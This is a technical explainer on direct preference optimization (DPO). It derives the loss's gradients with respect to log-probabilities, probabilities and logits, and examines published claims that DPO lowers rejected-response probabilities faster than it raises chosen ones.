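# How the DPO loss weights chosen and rejected responses, and why rejected probabilities keep falling

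## What does the DPO loss measure, and what is its gradient?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs neither the scoring model nor reinforcement learning. In the chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* of his RLHF textbook, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

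During DPO training, the gap between the better and the worse response often widens, as intended, but the model also becomes less likely to produce either of them. According to several papers, this happens because the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, lowers the probability of the worse response more strongly than it raises that of the better one. Whether this explanation is correct depends on the exact form of the loss and of its gradient, the derivatives an optimizer uses to update the model's weights.

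### Preference pairs and log-probabilities

In the usual notation, x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser). According to Lambert, the judge in most popular datasets today is a strong model that rates the outputs of other models. Sometimes a response is instead labeled chosen or rejected according to which model wrote it. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, were trained on chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Such data are off-policy, meaning that the responses come from somewhere other than the model being trained, while on-policy data are sampled from that model.

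A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token, which is how Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, write it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(first token | x) + log π(second token | x, first token) + …

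These sums quickly become large negative numbers. If a response has 40 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.287, each token's log-probability is about −1.25. The log-probability of the response is then about −50, and its probability is e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22. This is normal even for a good response, because there are so many ways to word one. Small changes per token also add up. If each token's probability falls from 0.287 to 0.273, the response's log-probability falls from about −50 to −52, making the whole response about seven times less likely.

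Raw log-probabilities are hard to compare between responses because a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. DPO therefore compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen model that is usually the checkpoint from which training starts. For each response, DPO computes a log-ratio, which is the log-probability under the model in training minus the log-probability under the reference model. When the two models are identical, every log-ratio is zero. A log-ratio of +3 means the response is e^3, or about 20, times as likely under the model in training as under the reference model, and a log-ratio of −3 means it is about 20 times less likely.

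### The margin and the loss

Write p_w and p_l for the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the chosen and the rejected response, and q_w and q_l for the same probabilities under the reference model. The margin is

m = β [ (log p_w − log q_w) − (log p_l − log q_l) ],

that is, the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected log-ratio, times a positive constant β. The default β in *Direct Preference Optimization* is 0.1, while Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, tried values from 0.005 to 0.1. The DPO loss for one pair is

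L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m).

The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of L over all pairs in the dataset.

The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. RLHF maximizes a reward r(x, y) minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the reference model. That problem has a known best solution, in which the optimal model gives each response its reference probability times e^(r/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert goes through the algebra line by line. Solving for the reward gives

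r(x, y) = β log [ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

A reward can therefore be expressed in terms of two language models. DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that y_w beats y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The constant Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels in the subtraction. Replacing the optimal model with the model being trained then gives σ(m).

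The DPO loss is the log-loss of a classifier that predicts which of two responses the judge preferred, where σ(m) is the probability it gives to the response the judge did prefer. At the first step of training, the model equals its reference, so every margin is 0, every σ(m) is 0.5, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, however likely its two responses are. A pair's loss falls toward zero as its margin grows, but never reaches it, because σ(m) is below 1 for any finite margin.

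The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so adding 5 to both, or subtracting 5 from both, changes neither m nor L. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification because the loss specifies how the difference should change but not how the probability of each response should change.

### From the loss to the gradient

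The derivation needs only the chain rule. The first step is to differentiate the loss with respect to the margin. Since −log σ(m) equals log(1 + e^−m),

dL/dm = −e^−m / (1 + e^−m) = −σ(−m).

The second step is to differentiate the margin with respect to the two log-probabilities. The reference terms log q_w and log q_l are constants, because the reference model is frozen, and they vanish. That leaves β for log p_w and −β for log p_l. Multiplying the two steps together gives

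∂L/∂(log p_w) = −β σ(−m) and ∂L/∂(log p_l) = +β σ(−m).

The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have the same size and opposite signs for every pair throughout training. At the start, with β = 0.1 and σ(0) = 0.5, each has size 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Raising the chosen log-probability by one unit therefore lowers the loss by about 0.05, as does lowering the rejected log-probability by one unit.

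An optimizer cannot set log-probabilities directly, though. It changes the model's weights, θ, and the log-probabilities move as a result. Let g_w be the gradient of log p_w with respect to the weights, and g_l the gradient of log p_l. Each is a long vector with one entry per weight. One more use of the chain rule gives the parameter gradient:

∇L = −β σ(−m) (g_w − g_l).

Lambert derives the same expression, and Yuan and colleagues start their analysis from it. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so each step goes in the direction +β σ(−m) (g_w − g_l).

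The vector g_w is the direction in weight space that raises the chosen log-probability fastest. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response, follows only g_w. DPO adds −g_l, the direction that lowers the rejected log-probability fastest.

The gradient weight σ(−m) equals 1 − σ(m), the probability that the implied classifier gives to the wrong ranking, so updates are larger for pairs the classifier gets badly wrong than for pairs it already ranks correctly. At a margin of −2 the weight is 0.88, at 0 it is 0.5, at 3 it is 0.047 and at 5 it is below 0.007. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this fading as a weak-gradient problem. In the experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization*, however, removing the weight could make the language model degenerate into meaningless text. The same weight multiplies both halves of the gradient, so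 as it shrinks, it reduces the push on the chosen and rejected responses by the same proportion.

The constant β appears twice in the gradient, once as a factor in front and once inside the margin. The gradient weight drops to 0.05 when the margin reaches about 2.9. With β = 0.1, that takes a difference of 29 between the two log-ratios, and with β = 0.01, it takes a difference of 294. A small β makes each step smaller, all else equal, but it also keeps the pair contributing to the gradient for much longer.

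Unlike other preference losses, DPO always gives the chosen and rejected log-probabilities equal coefficients. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of its response. Yuan and colleagues show that the coefficient on the chosen log-probability is then |y_l|/|y_w| times the coefficient on the rejected one, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the chosen log-probability gets twice the weight.

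However, equal coefficients do not make the two halves of the parameter gradient equal, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. The vectors g_w and g_l are each a sum over the tokens of their own response, and each token's contribution depends on the text before it and on weights that both responses share. One vector can be much longer than the other. They can also point in similar directions, in which case a step along −g_l also lowers the chosen log-probability. If the overlap is large enough, both likelihoods fall.

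### One pair in numbers

Some invented numbers show how little the loss constrains. Let β = 0.1, and let both responses have a log-probability of −50 under the reference model. Training starts from that model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Some time later the chosen response has a log-probability of −52 and the rejected response one of −60. The log-ratios are −2 and −10, and the margin is

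m = 0.1 × [ (−2) − (−10) ] = 0.8.

The loss has dropped by nearly half, to −log σ(0.8), or about 0.371. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31, as it would for any pair whose loss is falling.

Yet both responses are less likely than before, the chosen one by a factor of about 7 and the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. The fall of the rejected response added 1.0 to the margin, and the fall of the chosen response subtracted 0.2. A practitioner could see this in a training log. The original DPO code, which Lambert excerpts, computes β times each log-ratio under the names "chosen rewards" and "rejected rewards", and for this pair those would be −0.2 and −1.0.

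Quite different histories lead to the same loss. All the rows below start from −50 and −50.

| Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −52 (falls) | −60 (falls) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| −46 (rises) | −54 (falls) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| −42 (rises) | −50 (unchanged) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| −40 (rises) | −48 (rises) | 0.8 | 0.371 |

Most people would want the second or third row, and the fourth would be a failure if the rejected response is dangerous. The loss is the same for all four rows, and so are its derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities, because they depend only on β and m. Which row a real model ends up in therefore depends on g_w, g_l and the rest of the training data.

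The case in the first row occurs in practice. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with preference labels. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall while the margin grew. They also recorded a run with a margin-based loss in which both rose.

The DPO loss gives chosen and rejected log-probabilities equal weight, and a shared gradient weight scales both. But Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, concluded from the loss's gradient that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. Two months later, Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and listed a "drastic drop in rejected response likelihood" as the first of three basic defects of the method. Neither group made an algebra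 mistake. Chen and colleagues, who set out to repair the imbalance, call DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities "balanced by construction" and locate the asymmetry in the gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves.

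## Why is the gradient larger for the rejected probability?

The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are equal in size. The derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves usually differ, because the slope of log p is 1/p, so the same absolute change moves the logarithm of a small probability further than that of a large one.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, mapped the loss for a pair whose chosen and rejected responses have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Raising the chosen probability by 0.05, to 0.45, increases its logarithm by 0.12. Lowering the rejected probability by the same amount, from 0.1 to 0.05, reduces its logarithm by 0.69, which widens the gap between the two logarithms nearly six times as much. The logarithm is steeper at low probabilities, and Cho and colleagues attribute the dominance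 of rejected responses in DPO training to this curvature.

These analyses treat a response's probability as a variable that an optimizer could change freely. The probability-space gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

### Deriving the gradient ratio

Feng and colleagues divide each probability by its reference value and write

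x1 = p_w / q_w and x2 = p_l / q_l.

If x1 is 2, the chosen response is twice as likely as it was under the reference model. The log-ratios are log x1 and log x2, so the margin is m = β log(x1/x2), and e^−m equals (x2/x1)^β. Substituting this into the loss gives

L = −log [ x1^β / (x1^β + x2^β) ] = log(x1^β + x2^β) − β log x1.

Both terms depend on x1, and combining their derivatives over a common denominator gives

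∂L/∂x1 = β x1^(β−1) / (x1^β + x2^β) − β/x1 = −β x2^β / [ x1 (x1^β + x2^β) ].

Only the first term depends on x2:

∂L/∂x2 = β x2^(β−1) / (x1^β + x2^β).

Dividing the size of the chosen gradient by that of the rejected one gives the gradient ratio, in which every power of β cancels:

|∂L/∂x1| / |∂L/∂x2| = x2 / x1.

The fraction x2^β / (x1^β + x2^β) equals the gradient weight σ(−m), so the two derivatives are −β σ(−m) / x1 and +β σ(−m) / x2. Each is the derivative with respect to the corresponding log-probability, divided by x1 or x2. The two derivatives differ in size only because x1 and x2 differ.

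With β = 0.1, the sizes work out as follows.

| x1 | x2 | Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.43 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0095 | 19,000 | 1/2,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.46 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.107 | 0.027 | 4 |

The first row is the start of training. In the second row, the chosen response has become twice as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, and the rejected gradient is now 20 times the chosen one. The gradient weight has hardly changed, from 0.5 to 0.43, so nearly all of the difference comes from dividing by 2 for the chosen response and by 0.1 for the rejected one. In the last row, the model has moved the wrong way on this pair, and the chosen gradient is larger.

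Feng and colleagues conclude from the ratio x2/x1 that DPO mainly teaches a model what a poor response is and does little to teach it what a good one is. They offer this as an explanation for reports that models trained with DPO avoid bad answers but struggle to produce preferred ones. Their paper includes a mathematical analysis and a plot of the gradient field but no experiments, which they leave to future work.

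### The regions of the gradient field

The plot has x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, and an arrow at each point shows the direction and size of the steepest descent. In the top left corner, where the chosen response is unlikely and the rejected one is likely, the arrows point mainly toward a higher x1. With β = 0.1, x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 1, the chosen gradient is 6.1 and the rejected gradient is 0.06. Along the bottom, where x2 is very small, Feng and colleagues describe a flow that rapidly lowers x2 and barely changes x1. With the same β, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.01, the chosen gradient is 0.039 and the rejected gradient is 3.9.

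Training can be slow in the top right corner, where x1 and x2 are both large, but only because both gradients are small there. The loss has no saddle points (flat places that are not minima) in these two variables, because neither derivative is zero at any positive x1 and x2. Feng and colleagues suggest, however, that training could have trouble escaping saddle points in this corner.

Feng and colleagues also use the plot to explain why DPO works poorly after weak supervised fine-tuning, arguing that a badly prepared model starts in an unfavorable region. This argument depends on setting both reference probabilities to 1, which turns the axes into raw probabilities. They say that this only stretches or compresses the plot. That is true of its shape, but it also changes where a model starts. On the original axes, every pair starts at x1 = x2 = 1 when training begins from the reference model,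 however good the fine-tuning was. In raw probabilities, practically every real pair would start in the extreme lower left corner, because a 40-token response with a log-probability of −50, for example, has a probability very close to zero.

### What happens as the rejected probability approaches zero

Yan and colleagues do the same calculation in raw probabilities. They write z for p_l/p_w and α for (q_w/q_l)^β, so the loss for one pair is log(1 + αz^β). Their analysis supports three claims about DPO, which they call the 3D-properties, each with a corollary.

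The "drastic drop in rejected response likelihood" is the claim that the rejected likelihood changes much faster than the chosen one. Corollary 1 gives the ratio of the rejected gradient to the chosen one as −p_w/p_l, which is the inverse of Feng and colleagues' ratio without the reference values. As p_w rises and p_l falls, the rejected gradient grows larger relative to the chosen one.

"Degradation into response suppression" means that DPO gradually loses its ability to steer the chosen response and ends up merely suppressing the rejected one. Corollary 2 supports this with two limits. If p_l goes to zero while p_w stays where it is, then

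∂L/∂p_w → −αβ p_w^(−β−1) p_l^β → 0,

∂L/∂p_l → αβ p_w^(−β) p_l^(β−1) → ∞.

With β = 0.1, as the rejected probability p_l approaches zero, the chosen gradient shrinks in proportion to p_l^0.1, while the rejected gradient grows in proportion to p_l^−0.9. Near zero, each further 1,024-fold fall in p_l halves the chosen gradient and multiplies the rejected one by 512. For a 40-token response, a fall of that size requires the average log-probability per token to drop by only about 0.17.

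The rejected gradient goes to infinity only if β is below 1. At β = 1 it approaches the finite value α/p_w, and above 1 it goes to zero. In both of these cases the ratio of the chosen gradient to the rejected gradient still goes to zero, because the chosen gradient shrinks faster. In practice β is nearly always below 1, and Feng and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range.

A more serious restriction is that Corollary 2 keeps p_w fixed while the rejected probability collapses. Its conclusion that the chosen gradient vanishes need not hold when both probabilities collapse. In the earlier example, the pair's log-ratios fell to −2 and −10, so x1 is 0.135 and x2 is 0.000045. With β = 0.1, the rejected gradient is about 680, but the chosen gradient has also risen, from 0.05 to 0.23, because the chosen probability has fallen.

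The third property, the "dispersion effect on unseen responses", concerns that case. Yan and colleagues claim that both responses gradually become less likely during training, while responses outside the preference data become more likely. In Corollary 3 they reason that once p_l is close to zero, the gradient for p_w is too weak to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. It then tends to fall along with the rejected response's probability, because the two responses often share tokens and patterns. Since all probabilities must sum to one, the probability lost by the pair goes to other responses.

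The fall in the chosen probability in Corollary 3 depends on the added premise that the two responses are linked inside the model. The derivative with respect to p_w is negative everywhere, so if the optimizer could move the two probabilities independently, every step would raise the chosen one, however slightly. The premise is plausible, but it concerns the parameter gradient, and the size of the probability-space gradients does not establish it.

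### The same ratio in IPO, SimPO and SLiC

Yan and colleagues extend the calculation to other losses that train directly on preference pairs. One of them is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic function with a squared error:

L = [ log(x1/x2) − 1/(2η) ]²,

where η is a positive constant. Training pulls the difference between the two log-ratios toward the target 1/(2η). Yan and colleagues give its derivatives, whose sizes are 2 |log(x1/x2) − 1/(2η)| divided by p_w for the chosen response and by p_l for the rejected one. The gradient ratio is therefore p_l/p_w, exactly as in DPO.

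DPO and IPO differ in the factor common to both derivatives. In DPO, this factor shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. In IPO, it is zero at the target, and beyond the target both derivatives change sign. With η = 0.1, the target is 5. If the difference between the log-ratios overshoots to 7, descent in these coordinates raises the rejected probability and lowers the chosen one. The loss can therefore stop lowering the rejected probability even when the gradient ratio is very small.

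In SimPO, with its division by response length, the gradient ratio becomes

(|y_l| p_l) / (|y_w| p_w).

The lengths usually affect the ratio much less than the probabilities do. If the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one, the ratio doubles, but the two probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude.

As p_l goes to zero, the chosen gradient in SimPO goes to zero, as in DPO. A lemma by Yan and colleagues covers the rejected gradient, whose limit depends on how β compares with the length of the rejected response in tokens:

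- If β is greater than |y_l|, the rejected gradient goes to 0.
- If β equals |y_l|, it approaches a finite constant.
- If β is less than |y_l|, it goes to infinity.

The proof for SimPO follows the DPO calculation, with β/|y_l| in place of β. For large margins, the gradient weight is proportional to p_l^(β/|y_l|), and dividing by p_l leaves the exponent β/|y_l| − 1. The sign of this exponent determines the limit as p_l approaches 0. Yan and colleagues note that β is normally smaller than the response length, so they expect the drastic drop in SimPO too. With β = 2 and a rejected response of 100 tokens, the exponent is −0.98, slightly more negative than DPO's −0.9 at β = 0.1, so dividing by length does not slow the gradient's growth in this limit.

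The sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) loss compares the gap between the two log-probabilities with a threshold δ and adds a separate term that raises the chosen response's probability. When the gap is below δ, the derivatives have sizes (1 + η)/p_w and 1/p_l, where η here is the strength of the added term. When the gap is above δ, the rejected gradient is zero and only the chosen one remains. The gradients of all four losses divide by the probabilities somewhere, but the losses differ in whether and when they stop pushing the rejected response down.

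### When the ratio is below 1

Feng and colleagues state that x2/x1 is below 1 "for any pairwise preference data". They argue that x1 tends to rise above 1 and x2 tends to fall below 1 as optimization progresses, so x2 must be smaller than x1. This assumes that training has already moved x1 and x2 in the intended directions. In the top left corner of their own gradient field, the ratio is well above 1.

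The exact condition follows from the definition of the margin. Because m = β log(x1/x2), the gradient ratio is

x2/x1 = e^(−m/β).

The gradient ratio is 1 when the margin is zero, below 1 when the margin is positive, and above 1 when it is negative. A positive margin means the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio has risen relative to the reference, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.3 gives a gradient ratio of about 1/20, and a margin of 1 gives about 1/22,000.

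In these coordinates, the gradient ratio is the margin on another scale. A ratio below 1 means the model now separates the pair better than its reference did, which is what DPO trains it to do. At the first step the two gradients are equal for every pair, so unequal gradients cannot explain why the rejected response would start to fall faster than the chosen one.

Later papers differ in how carefully they state the condition. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, extended the claim to models that take images as well as text, and wrote that the ratio is below 1 for "any regular preference pair". They used this to argue that most of the value of preference training comes from the rejected responses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SGDPO*, linked the inequality to the progress of training, as did Chen and colleagues.

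For raw probabilities, the ratio of the chosen gradient to the rejected gradient is instead p_l/p_w, so it exceeds 1 whenever the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one, whatever the margin. Chen and colleagues give an example with a chosen probability of 0.10 and a rejected probability of 0.02. If the reference probabilities are equal, the gradient ratio is 1/5 in either set of coordinates. If the reference probabilities are also 0.10 and 0.02, as they would be before any training, the ratio in raw probabilities is still 1/5, but x2/x1 is 1.

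Over whole responses such differences become enormous, largely because of length. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −80 under the reference model and the rejected one has −50. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1.25, a chosen response only 24 tokens longer is enough to produce this gap. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the chosen response's raw probability is then e^30, or about ten trillion, times the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the rejected gradient becomes larger only when the margin passes 3, and by then the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.05. For such a pair, the chosen response therefore has the larger raw-probability gradient through most of the training that matters. If the lengths were swapped, the rejected gradient would be ten trillion times larger at the start of training.

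### Balanced and imbalanced losses

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the asymmetry into a definition. They call a preference loss balanced if

E[ ∂L/∂p_w + ∂L/∂p_l ] = 0,

where E is the average over the data. The derivatives have opposite signs, so they cancel when their sizes match. If they do not cancel, Ma and colleagues call the loss positively imbalanced when the chosen derivative is larger and negatively imbalanced otherwise. They state as a corollary, without a proof, that the DPO loss is negatively imbalanced, and they regard this as the root cause of its weaknesses.

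For one DPO pair, the sum inside the brackets is

β σ(−m) (1/p_l − 1/p_w).

It is positive if the rejected response is less likely than the chosen one, negative if the chosen response is less likely, and zero if they are equally likely. Whether DPO is negatively imbalanced on average therefore depends on the dataset and the model. In designing their correction, Ma and colleagues allow for pairs where the chosen response is less likely.

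The average is also an odd summary of a dataset, because the terms 1/p_l and 1/p_w are largest for the least likely responses. If two responses have equal gradient weights, one with a log-probability of −300 contributes about 10^108 times as much to the average as one with −50. In practice, a single very long response can determine the sign of the average. If that response is a chosen one, DPO counts as positively imbalanced on that dataset.

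The DPO loss and the loss of a separate reward model in RLHF are equally balanced when each is differentiated with respect to its scores. Ma and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both find reward model training balanced, in contrast to DPO, but they use scores as the variables for the reward model and probabilities for DPO. A reward model gives each response a score r, and its loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), so the derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal in size. The corresponding scores in DPO are β log x1 and β log x2, and the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to them are −σ(−m) and +σ(−m), which are also equal in size. Differentiating the reward model's loss with respect to e^r instead of r would introduce the factor 1/e^r, and with it the imbalance.

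In an appendix, Yan and colleagues move one step closer to the model's weights and compute the gradient with respect to the logits, the numbers from which a language model computes the probability of each token. The factor 1/p cancels, which leaves both halves of the gradient with the factor αβ(p_l/p_w)^β. For small p_l, this is β times the gradient weight. Yan and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected gradients are on the same scale at the token level, and that DPO may not cause numerical instability when the model generates a single token. They maintain, though, that the 3D-properties still affect whole responses.

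## Does the larger gradient make the rejected probability fall faster?

A larger gradient with respect to a probability does not by itself make that probability change faster, because the optimizer adjusts the model's weights rather than the probabilities. The speed also depends on how far the probability moves for a given change in the weights. The probability of an unlikely response moves very little, which offsets its larger gradient. Several papers nevertheless treat the larger gradient as if it meant faster change. Yan and colleagues use the ratio p_w/p_l to infer "a more rapid decline" in the likelihood of the rejected response, and Chen and colleagues write that the imbalance in gradients reflects the different rates at which the two probabilities change during training.

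### Why the factor 1/p cancels

By the chain rule, the rejected half of the parameter gradient is a product of two factors:

(∂L/∂p_l) · ∇p_l.

The first factor is the probability-space gradient, βσ(−m)/p_l. The second is the gradient of p_l with respect to the weights. Because the derivative of log p is 1/p, this equals p_l g_l, where g_l is the gradient of log p_l. Multiplying the two factors cancels p_l and gives βσ(−m) g_l. The chosen half becomes −βσ(−m) g_w in the same way. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes the result with one common coefficient in front of both halves.

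Two papers stop one step short of this cancellation. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, write the parameter gradient as

∇L = −β σ(−m) ( ∇p_w / p_w − ∇p_l / p_l )

and conclude that its norm becomes extremely large as p_l approaches zero. In their account, the rejected response then dominates the update, and the chosen response falls with it because the two share tokens. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same expression and infer that updates get stronger for outputs that are already unlikely. The expression is correct, but ∇p_l shrinks in proportion to p_l, so dividing it by p_l does not make it explode.

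A softmax turns a list of logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) shows that a probability p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as its own logit changes. The table multiplies this rate by 1/p for a rejected response that becomes less and less likely, which cancels the p and leaves 1 − p.

| Rejected probability p | 1/p | Slope p(1 − p) | Product |
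|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.0196 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.00009999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.000000999999 | 0.999999 |

Between the second row and the last, 1/p grows 20,000-fold, but the product grows by only 2%. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the general rule. The derivative of an outcome's log probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit, and −q with respect to the logit of another outcome with probability q. None of these derivatives can exceed 1 in size. Houliston and colleagues are therefore right in a limited sense. The derivative with respect to an outcome's own logit is larger at a probability of 0.01 (0.99) than at 0.90 (0.10), but it is almost the same at 0.000001 as at 0.01.

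The gradient weight makes the actual update smaller still. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected probability falls from its reference value of 0.02 to 0.000001, while the chosen probability stays at its reference value. The gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27, and the rejected half of the gradient on the rejected logit drops from 0.49β to 0.27β, whereas Xiao and colleagues would expect an enormous increase.

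Supervised fine-tuning shows that a large derivative with respect to a response's probability doesn't imply an equally large gradient on the weights. Its loss for one response is −log p_w, whose derivative with respect to p_w is −1/p_w. For a 40-token response with a log-probability of −50, the derivative's magnitude is about 5 × 10^21. If gradients of this size reached the weights, nobody could fine-tune a language model on ordinary text.

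The cancellation also changes the interpretation of InfoPO, the alternative loss −log p_w + p_l/q_l that Xiao and colleagues propose. They compare its rejected gradient, ∇p_l/q_l, with DPO's ∇p_l/p_l, and attribute the smaller norm to dividing by a fixed reference probability. Substituting p_l g_l for ∇p_l turns InfoPO's term into (p_l/q_l) g_l. At the start of training this coefficient is 1, the same as the coefficient on g_w, and it shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely. InfoPO therefore does weaken the push on the rejected response, but it does this by adding a factor of p_l that DPO lacks, because DPO's gradient had no explosion to remove.

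### One softmax over whole responses

The cancellation rules out an explosion, but comparing how fast the two probabilities change requires a model of how the weights affect them. In the simplest model, each complete response to a prompt has its own logit, s, which the optimizer can change independently of the others. A single softmax over all possible responses gives their probabilities.

The softmax divides every probability by the same sum, so that sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, as *MetaSteer* (2026) shows line by line. What remains is

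log p_w − log p_l = s_w − s_l.

The DPO loss therefore depends on only two logits. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent raises s_w by δ = ηβσ(−m), lowers s_l by δ, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

The probabilities of the other responses change anyway, because all of them must sum to one. For a small step, the log-probability of any response changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is p_w δ − p_l δ. Writing d for p_w − p_l, the three kinds of response change as follows:

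- log p_w changes by δ(1 − d),
- log p_l changes by −δ(1 + d),
- the log-probability of every other response changes by −δd.

The last line agrees with a calculation in *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) of how such a step affects an unrelated token. Other responses lose probability when the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, and gain it when the chosen response is less likely.

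Because d always lies between −1 and 1, each step raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, even when the step is large. No other logit rises as much as s_w, so the sum in the denominator grows by a smaller factor than the chosen response's numerator.

Ma and colleagues arrive at the same result by another route. They let the logits depend on shared weights, but assume that the gradients of different logits have about the same length, g, and are nearly orthogonal, so that moving one logit barely moves another. They also set β to 1. Their Theorem 1 says that a DPO step changes the two logits by

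+ηg²(1 − κ) and −ηg²(1 − κ),

where κ is σ(m), so 1 − κ is the gradient weight. Theorem 2 adds up the effect of all pairs in an epoch:

Δp_i = γ p_i ( w_i − Σ_j w_j p_j ), with γ = ηg².

Here w_i is the sum of the gradient weights of the pairs in which response i is chosen, minus the sum for the pairs in which it is rejected. For a single pair, w is σ(−m) for the chosen response, −σ(−m) for the rejected one and zero for all others. The sum on the right is then σ(−m)d, and with δ = γσ(−m) the theorem gives

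Δp_w = δ p_w (1 − d) and Δp_l = −δ p_l (1 + d).

Dividing by p_w and p_l gives the changes in the log-probabilities. In Theorem 1 of Ma and colleagues, DPO moves the two logits by equal amounts, although they call gradient imbalance the root cause of DPO's weaknesses.

Under Theorem 2, a chosen response can lose probability when a prompt has several pairs, but not when it has only one. A response with a positive w_i still loses probability if w_i is below the weighted average, for instance because a more likely response wins many more comparisons.

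### The example of 0.10 and 0.02

In Chen and colleagues' example, the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the probability-space gradient is five times larger for the rejected response. But with d = 0.08, a DPO step in the single-softmax model raises the chosen probability by 0.092δ and lowers the rejected one by 0.0216δ, so the chosen probability changes more than four times as much.

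The next table compares this pair with three others. Its third column gives the ratio of the rejected gradient to the chosen one, both with respect to raw probabilities.

| p_w | p_l | Rejected ÷ chosen gradient | Change in log p_w | Change in log p_l | Change in p_w | Change in p_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | +0.92δ | −1.08δ | +0.092δ | −0.0216δ |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | +1.08δ | −0.92δ | +0.0216δ | −0.092δ |
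| 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | +0.15δ | −1.85δ | +0.135δ | −0.0925δ |
| e^−46 | e^−54 | 2,981 | +δ | −δ | +1.1 × 10^−20 δ | −3.5 × 10^−24 δ |

In absolute terms, the probability of the more likely response changes more in every row. This holds whenever other responses have some probability, because the chosen change exceeds the rejected one in size by δd(1 − p_w − p_l), which then has the same sign as d. *ExPO* (2025) likewise notes that, for a softmax of independent logits, updates to high-probability samples have a larger impact. The raw-probability gradient is larger for the less likely response, so ranking the responses by that gradient gives the wrong order for absolute changes.

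The log-probability with the larger gradient does change faster, but the ratio of the gradients can greatly overstate the difference in speed. In the first row, one gradient is five times the other, but the speeds differ by only 17%. In the last row, where the probabilities are typical of whole responses, the gradients differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, but the speeds agree to about 20 decimal places.

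The single-softmax model therefore predicts that, for whole responses, the chosen log-probability rises about as much as the rejected one falls. For example, if both responses start at a log-probability of −50 and β = 0.1, the chosen response would be at −46 and the rejected one at −54 when the margin reaches 0.8. Most practitioners would be happy with this outcome, but training often doesn't produce it.

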